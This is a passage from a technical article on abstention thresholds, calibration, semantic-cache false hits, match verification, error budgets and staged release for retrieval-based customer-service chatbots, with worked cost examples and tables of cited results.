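Let p be the probability that the top candidate is right, b the benefit of a right reply, c the cost of a wrong one and h the cost of a handover. Sending the reply is worth pb − (1 − p)c on average, and handing over is worth −h. The chatbot should therefore send the reply only if

$$p\,b - (1-p)\,c > -h \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > \frac{c-h}{b+c}$$

Suppose a right reply scores 1, a wrong reply scores −9 and a handover scores −1. The threshold for p, the probability that the reply is right, is then (9 − 1)/(1 + 9), or 0.8. At p = 0.9, sending the reply scores 0 on average, which is better than the −1 for a handover. At p = 0.7, it scores −2 on average, so the handover is better.

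The threshold rises with the penalty for a wrong reply and falls with the penalty for a handover. If the penalty for a wrong reply is 99 instead of 9, the threshold is 0.98. If it is 9 but a handover at night means waiting until morning and has a penalty of 4, the threshold drops to 0.5. When the penalty for a handover is larger than the penalty for a wrong reply, the threshold is negative and the chatbot should always reply. A team that gets this result should first check whether it has set the penalty for wrong replies too low.

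Asking the user a question can be better than either replying at once or handing over the conversation. Suppose the probability p that the stored reply is right is 0.7, a right reply is worth 1, a wrong one is worth −9, and a handover is worth −1. Replying at once then has an average value of −2. If a question such as "Do you mean your card or your account?" raises p to 0.95 but annoys the user enough to subtract 0.5, asking it first has an average value of −0.5 + 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.

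The costs need not be precise, but p has to be roughly right, and a selector's score can be a poor estimate of it.

### Why a cut-off on the score can fail

A chatbot can send the top candidate only if its score is above a cut-off, but this works only when the selector gives its mistakes lower scores than its correct choices. A selector that relies on shared words can give a flawed candidate the highest score. In the copied-utterance example, BERT scored the copy 0.993 and the true reply 0.813, so a cut-off of 0.9 would accept the copy and reject the true reply. No cut-off could accept the true reply and reject the copy, because the copy scored higher.

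Even with random negatives, a cut-off on the top score works poorly. Feng, Mehri and colleagues (2020), in *None of the Above*, removed the right reply from half of the Ubuntu test cases and asked whether a system could tell which ones. They used a selector built on an older recurrent network and compared the best cut-off with a small logistic regression, a simple classifier that sees the scores of all the candidates:

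| Method | Detecting a missing right reply (average F1) | Right reply sent when present |
|---|---|---|
| Cut-off on the top probability | 60.1 | 48.8% |
| Cut-off on the top raw score | 64.2 | 50.1% |
| Classifier using all the raw scores | 80.5 | 62.8% |

F1 runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a method makes fewer errors of both kinds. The classifier reached 87.8 in another version of the test that added a "none of the above" placeholder to the list, but the table gives a fairer comparison because all three methods used the same candidates. Raw scores also worked better than probabilities, which makes sense if converting scores to probabilities removes information about how well the whole pool fits.

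The classifier takes little compute and works with any selector that outputs scores. A team that builds one should sort the scores first, so that the classifier cannot learn from the order of the candidates in the test data. The team should also train it on labelled live pools, because Feng and colleagues' wrong replies were random, and a pool in which a flawed candidate scores 0.99 may look just like a pool with a good reply.

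### Calibration

A selector is *calibrated* if its probabilities match how often it is right. Of all the replies to which it gives a probability of 0.8, about 80% should be acceptable. The usual measure is the *expected calibration error* (ECE). It sorts n predictions into bands by probability, takes the gap in each band between the average probability and the share that were right, and averages the gaps:

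$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{i} \frac{n_i}{n}\,\bigl|\,\text{average probability}_i - \text{share right}_i\,\bigr|$$

where nᵢ is the number of predictions in band i. A low ECE can hide a serious error in one band. Here is a made-up example with 1,000 labelled turns, using the earlier costs of 9 for a wrong reply and 1 for a handover:

| Average score of the top reply | Turns | Acceptable | Total value if sent | Total value if handed over |
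|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 150 | 60% | −450 | −150 |
| 0.94 | 250 | 88% | −50 | −250 |
| 0.80 | 300 | 82% | −240 | −300 |
| 0.50 | 300 | 50% | −1,200 | −300 |

The ECE is only about 0.08, but the top band is wrong by 39 points because it contains many replies that repeat the user. Handing over all 1,000 turns would be worth −1,000. The best single cut-off, which sends the first three bands, is worth −1,040, so the team would do better without the chatbot. Sending only the two middle bands is worth −740. In practice, the team would try to find out what is wrong with the top band and remove the faulty candidates before ranking, instead of withholding every reply that scores 0.99.

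The mix of right and wrong candidates also affects calibration. If a selector is trained and calibrated on equal numbers of each, then in similarly balanced data, nine out of ten replies to which it gives a probability of 0.9 are right. If the live pools instead contain nine wrong candidates for every right one, wrong replies with this score become nine times as common relative to right ones, so only half of the replies scored 0.9 are right.

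Penha and Hauff (2021), in *On the Calibration and Uncertainty of Neural Learning to Rank Models*, measured how calibration changes when the test data differs from the training data. They trained BERT selectors on three sets of support conversations, with wrong replies from a keyword search. The table averages their results:

| Test data | R10@1 | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Same source and same kind of wrong reply | 70% | 0.004 |
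| Conversations from another source | 44% | 0.017 |
| Wrong replies chosen by another method | 27% | 0.029 |

The calibration error was 4.6 times as high on conversations from a different source and 7.9 times as high when a different method supplied the wrong replies. All three errors look small in these tests, which had equal numbers of right and wrong replies, but calibration got worse when Penha and Hauff added more wrong ones.

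The last row includes tests with random wrong replies, which should be easy to reject, but the selector trained on Ubuntu fell from 83.4% to 31.8% on them. The reason may be that its training negatives all shared words with the context, so it learned to treat low overlap as a sign of a right reply. The paper does not test this explanation, but the drop is another reason to include some random negatives in training. It also means a new search step can make an old cut-off meaningless, even if the selector and the stored replies stay the same.

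Lee, Park and Choi (2021), in *Evaluating Predictive Uncertainty under Distributional Shift on Dialogue Dataset*, damaged the context gradually. They replaced words with synonyms that did not occur in the training data, or deleted the earliest sentences. Their BERT selector chose among ten candidates from everyday conversations, nine of them random. They also tried two remedies:

- *Temperature scaling* divides every score by the same number before converting the scores into probabilities. With two candidates that score 4 and 0, dividing by 2 lowers the first one's probability from 98% to 88%. The best number comes from held-out data.
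- An *ensemble* averages the predictions of several selectors, here five, that differ only in the random choices made during training.

| Context | Accuracy, one selector | ECE, one selector | ECE, temperature scaling | ECE, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 89.5% | 0.035 | 0.009 | 0.018 |
| 20% of words replaced | 79.0% | 0.072 | 0.018 | 0.024 |
| 50% of words replaced | 44.1% | 0.259 | 0.156 | 0.183 |
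| Five of six sentences deleted | 74.2% | 0.093 | 0.031 | 0.056 |

Some of the loss of accuracy is reasonable, because the substituted words often changed the meaning. The calibration error is harder to excuse, because a selector should become less confident when it cannot interpret a damaged context. With half of the words replaced, the selector's probabilities were off by 26 percentage points on average.

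Temperature scaling worked well for mild damage and takes almost no computation, but it doesn't change the order of the candidates, so a copied utterance that outranks the right reply will still do so. The ensemble was also more accurate, at 91.1% on unaltered text and 48.7% with half of the words replaced, but it takes five times the computation. In Penha and Hauff's tests, ensembles raised the calibration error in some cases and lowered it by 14% on average, which is small compared with a 7.9-fold increase.

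Disagreement between predictions may be more useful than their average for deciding when to withhold a reply. Penha and Hauff ran one selector several times with random parts of the network switched off and measured how much each candidate's score varied. They then trained a classifier to detect pools without a right reply. Adding this variation to the average scores raised the classifier's F1 by a mean of 33%. For the selector trained on Ubuntu and tested with random wrong replies, F1 rose from 0.565 to 0.942 on a scale from 0 to 1. The classifier was trained on labelled examples of each new condition, so a team would need labelled pools from its own system to expect a similar gain.

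### Semantic caches and false hits

The same problem now occurs in semantic caches, a standard commercial product. AWS's *Overview of semantic caching* advertises cutting the cost of running a language model by up to 86%. A cache usually turns each question into a vector and reuses the nearest stored answer if the cosine similarity is above a threshold. Cosine similarity equals 1 when two vectors point the same way. A *false hit* is a reused answer that is wrong for the new question.

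Two questions with similar wording can need different answers. Chakraborty, Nath and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Caching for Structurally Similar Prompts and Responses*, give the example of a shopping assistant that receives a request for a USB-C cable and reuses its stored response to a request for AAA batteries. The requests have almost the same wording, but the stored response is wrong because they name different products.

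Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity Is Not Validity*, measured how often this happens with real prompts. They counted a hit as valid if a benchmark lists the two prompts as equivalent. With a similarity threshold of 0.90, most hits were invalid on two of the three sets:

| Prompts | Number | Valid hits |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 63,796 | 15.8% |
| Web search | 60,000 | 14.2% |
| Classification tasks | 45,000 | 53.3% |

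These rates depend heavily on the model that produces the vectors. The one used here, e5, gives most pairs of texts a high similarity, so 0.90 is less strict than it sounds.

A higher similarity threshold reduces false hits but does not remove their cause. According to *Asynchronous Verified Semantic Caching for Tiered LLM Architectures* (2026), the scores of right and wrong matches overlap so much that a single threshold either lets through too many errors or makes the cache nearly useless.

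### Checking a match before reuse

Rathore, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Conversational Query Engine for Mixed-Modality Heterogeneous Enterprise Data Sources*, describe a system at PayPal that answers analysts' questions about the business. Its cache treats similarity as only the first of several checks. Questions about user numbers in the first quarters of 2024 and 2025 often have a similarity above 0.95, as do questions about revenue growth and revenue decline. The cache reuses an answer only if the match passes every check:

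1. The two questions have similar vectors.
2. They concern the same entities, such as the measure, region and period.
3. They ask for the same kind of answer, for instance a single figure or a comparison.
4. They have the same polarity, so "growth" does not match "decline".
5. The stored answer is still current.

If any check fails, the system generates a new answer. The extra checks take about 20 milliseconds. A reused answer takes 408 milliseconds on average, and a new one takes 3,420.

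Rathore and colleagues tested the cache on 200 questions, which they expanded from 50 handwritten ones:

| Type of question | Questions | Answer reused |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase, safe to reuse | 54 | 47 |
| Different entity | 62 | 0 |
| Different kind of question | 36 | 0 |
| Reversed meaning | 30 | 0 |
| Other difficult cases | 18 | 0 |

The cache had no false hits, although all 146 unsuitable questions passed the similarity filter. The seven paraphrases it missed all failed that filter. No similarity threshold could have accepted these paraphrases and rejected the unsuitable questions, because the paraphrases scored lower than every one of those questions.

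This is good evidence that the extra checks catch the faults they target. It does not show how often false hits occur in ordinary traffic, because the team chose the questions to fool a similarity filter. Zero failures in 146 cases would normally suggest a true failure rate of no more than about 2% on such questions, but the uncertainty is larger here because the cases came from only 38 handwritten ones. Users may also ask questions that none of the checks covers.

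A customer service chatbot could use similar checks on its stored replies. A reply about a credit card should not follow a question about a savings account, and "your train was not late" should not follow a complaint about a late train. Simple rules can catch many such cases if each stored reply has labels for its product, its date and the facts it assumes. A language model can check the rest, though this adds some delay.

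A checker also makes mistakes. *Asynchronous Verified Semantic Caching for Tiered LLM Architectures* bounds the errors added when a language model approves cache matches for later use. If a share q of all traffic receives an answer approved this way and the model wrongly approves a share ε of matches, the approvals add at most εq to the error rate. With q = 20% and ε = 5%, the added errors affect at most 1% of all questions.

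### Keeping errors within a budget

Some caches start from an error budget, the largest acceptable share of questions that receive a wrong stored answer. Cui, Ma and Tang (2026), in *Semantic Caches for LLM Web Services Leave Their Error Budget Unspent*, tested several designs with budgets of 0.5%, 1% and 2% on five streams of questions, which makes 15 combinations:

| Method | Combinations within budget | Worst error, as a multiple of the budget |
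|---|---|---|
| Fixed similarity threshold of 0.97 | 9 of 15 | 10.3 |
| Fixed similarity threshold of 0.99 | 10 of 15 | 5.2 |
| Threshold set once, on the first 10% of the stream | 12 of 15 | 18.0 |
| vCache, which learns a separate rule for each stored question | 14 of 15 | 1.4 |
| Surplus, the paper's own method | 15 of 15 | 0.8 |

The threshold that was set only once did worst on a stream in which the topics arrived one after another, so the first 10% did not resemble the rest. A shop's chatbot could have the same problem if the team sets its threshold in October and customers later start asking about Christmas deliveries.

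Surplus avoids this by auditing itself. When it is about to reuse an answer, it sometimes asks the language model for a new one instead and checks whether the stored answer would have been right. If it audits a random share φ of these cases and finds A wrong answers, the estimated number of wrong answers that users received is

$$\frac{1-\phi}{\phi}\,A$$

With φ = 5% and six wrong answers found, the estimated number of errors is 19 × 6, or 114. This estimate is correct on average, even if the traffic changes, because the audits are random. When estimated errors exceed the budget, Surplus becomes stricter.

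The error budget is a share of all questions, including those the cache does not answer. With a 1% budget, Surplus answered 6.9% of the web searches from its store, so about 14.5% of those stored answers could be wrong without exceeding the budget. A chatbot team should also set a limit on the share of sent replies that are wrong.

The guarantee also depends on who judges the answers. *Many Steps into One* (2026) tested a cache modelled on vCache and found that 62% to 92% of its hits were wrong when compared with the correct answers. The cache's guarantee covers only disagreement with the language model, which was often wrong on this test. For staff-written replies, people should judge at least a sample of the audits.

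Iyengar, Kompella and colleagues (2025), in *A Generative Caching System for Large Language Models*, vary the threshold with the situation. Their cache requires a closer match for computer code than for ordinary text, and accepts a looser one when a new answer would be slow or expensive. This fits the abstention rule, in which the threshold is lower when not replying has worse consequences. But the system also lowers its threshold while users seem satisfied, which is risky for customer service because a customer who receives the wrong refund policy may be satisfied until the company rejects the claim.

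Chakraborty and colleagues instead adapt the stored answer to the new request, for instance by replacing "AAA batteries" with "USB-C cable". More than 83% of requests in a shopping test could use the cache this way. They intend the method for actions that users can undo and consider it less suitable for open conversation. A company that must approve every reply could approve templates with blanks for a product or date, but it would have to check what goes into the blanks.

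### Are vetted replies safe?

A chatbot restricted to a fixed store of approved replies can still give the wrong reply to a question, so it may do more harm than companies sometimes argue. The restriction does prevent invented policies and abusive language.

An article on the software news site InfoQ describes wrong replies from a banking cache. For "I don't want this card anymore", the cache returned instructions for closing an investment account, with 88.7% confidence. A business owner who no longer wanted an account received instructions for cancelling automatic payments, with 84.9% confidence. The cache told someone looking for a cash machine how to check a loan balance. With a similarity threshold of 0.7, the false positive rate reached 99% for some models.

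The instructions for closing an investment account are correct and would help the right customer, but a customer who only wanted to cancel a card could follow them and sell investments by mistake. The article reports no case of this, so its examples show how such harm could arise but not how often it does.

The risk is greater in health care. The stored reply "That sounds like a sensible plan" is harmless after a patient says they will walk every day, but dangerous after they say they will stop taking their insulin. Any reply that reassures, confirms or gives permission can cause similar harm, because its meaning depends almost entirely on the message before it.

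Reviewers can take this into account by asking what would happen if each reply followed the worst plausible question. The answer gives a cost for that reply, and the abstention rule turns the cost into a threshold. These examples again use a benefit of 1 and a handover cost of 1:

| Stored reply | Harm if misplaced | Cost | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Could you tell me a little more?" | A wasted turn | 1 | 0 |
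| "We open at nine." | A wasted trip | 3 | 0.50 |
| "Yes, you can claim a refund." | A promise the company may have to honour | 9 | 0.80 |
| "Yes, that is safe to take." | Serious injury | 199 | 0.99 |

The costs are only illustrative. To show with reasonable confidence that a reply like the one in the last row is right 99% of the time, a team would need about 300 labelled uses without an error. Few teams will have that many for one reply, so it is safer to reword the reply to state its own conditions, such as "Adults can take this medicine with food", or to leave the question to a pharmacist.

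One wrong reply can also do far more damage than another that is equally likely. Suppose a candidate has a 90% chance of being right, and a correct reply scores 1. If every error scores −9, sending the candidate has an expected score of 0, which is better than a handover. If there is instead an 8% chance of an error that scores −2 and a 2% chance of one that scores −99, the expected score is 0.9 − 0.16 − 1.98, or about −1.2, and the handover is better.

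If a user mentions self-harm, abuse or a medical emergency, the chatbot should follow a fixed procedure instead of passing the message to the reply selector. The team should test this step separately, using messages that contain indirect wording and misspellings.

### A release procedure

**1. Set separate limits before testing.** A single limit on wrong replies would let a large number of harmless successes offset a few serious failures. The table gives possible limits for a shop that also sells medicines. The last column shows how many labelled turns without that error would support the limit, by the 3/n rule of thumb:

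| Error | Limit, share of all turns | Turns needed with no such error |
|---|---|---|
| Off topic or unhelpful | 5% | 60 |
| Contradicts what the user said | 1% | 300 |
| Wrongly promises money | 0.2% | 1,500 |
| Unsafe advice about a medicine | 0.01% | 30,000 |

A measured rate below the limit is not enough if the sample is small. Two contradictions in 500 turns give a measured rate of 0.4%, but the true rate could still be about 1.3%, so the test has not shown that the chatbot meets a 1% limit. No team is likely to label 30,000 turns before release, so for the last type of error, the team should remove the risky replies from the store or allow them only after a fixed set of questions.

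**2. Developers should choose the abstention thresholds on one set of labelled live pools and test them on another.** The test results should include the share of turns in which the chatbot replied, the share of those replies that were wrong, and the share of good replies that it withheld. If they gave only the share of wrong replies, a chatbot that hands over almost every turn would look excellent.

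The chatbot should launch in stages. At first, it can run silently while staff answer users, so the team can compare its choices with the staff's. It can then answer perhaps 1% of users, then 10%, then everyone. Each stage should last long enough to test the limits that matter most at that scale, and the team should decide in advance which results would stop the launch.

**4. Staff should review a random sample of replies as well as complaints.** Users complain only about the errors they notice. If the chatbot sends 50,000 replies in a week and staff find seven wrong ones in a random 2%, the best estimate is 350 wrong replies that week, with a plausible range of about 140 to 720. Staff should also review some withheld replies, because a chatbot that has become too cautious draws few complaints about wrong answers. Each confirmed failure can become a new test case, and a cluster of similar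 failures may call for a new rule or more training data.

**5. The team should retest after any change to the reply store or the first search.** A new reply can outrank a correct old one, and deleting a reply can leave some questions with no acceptable candidate. A new search method changes which wrong replies the selector must reject, so the old thresholds may no longer give the same error rates. Before the change reaches users, the team should label new candidate pools, set the thresholds again and repeat the tests for the most serious errors. The log should record which versions of the store, search and selector produced each reply, so the team can trace a failure and return to the previous version while fixing it.
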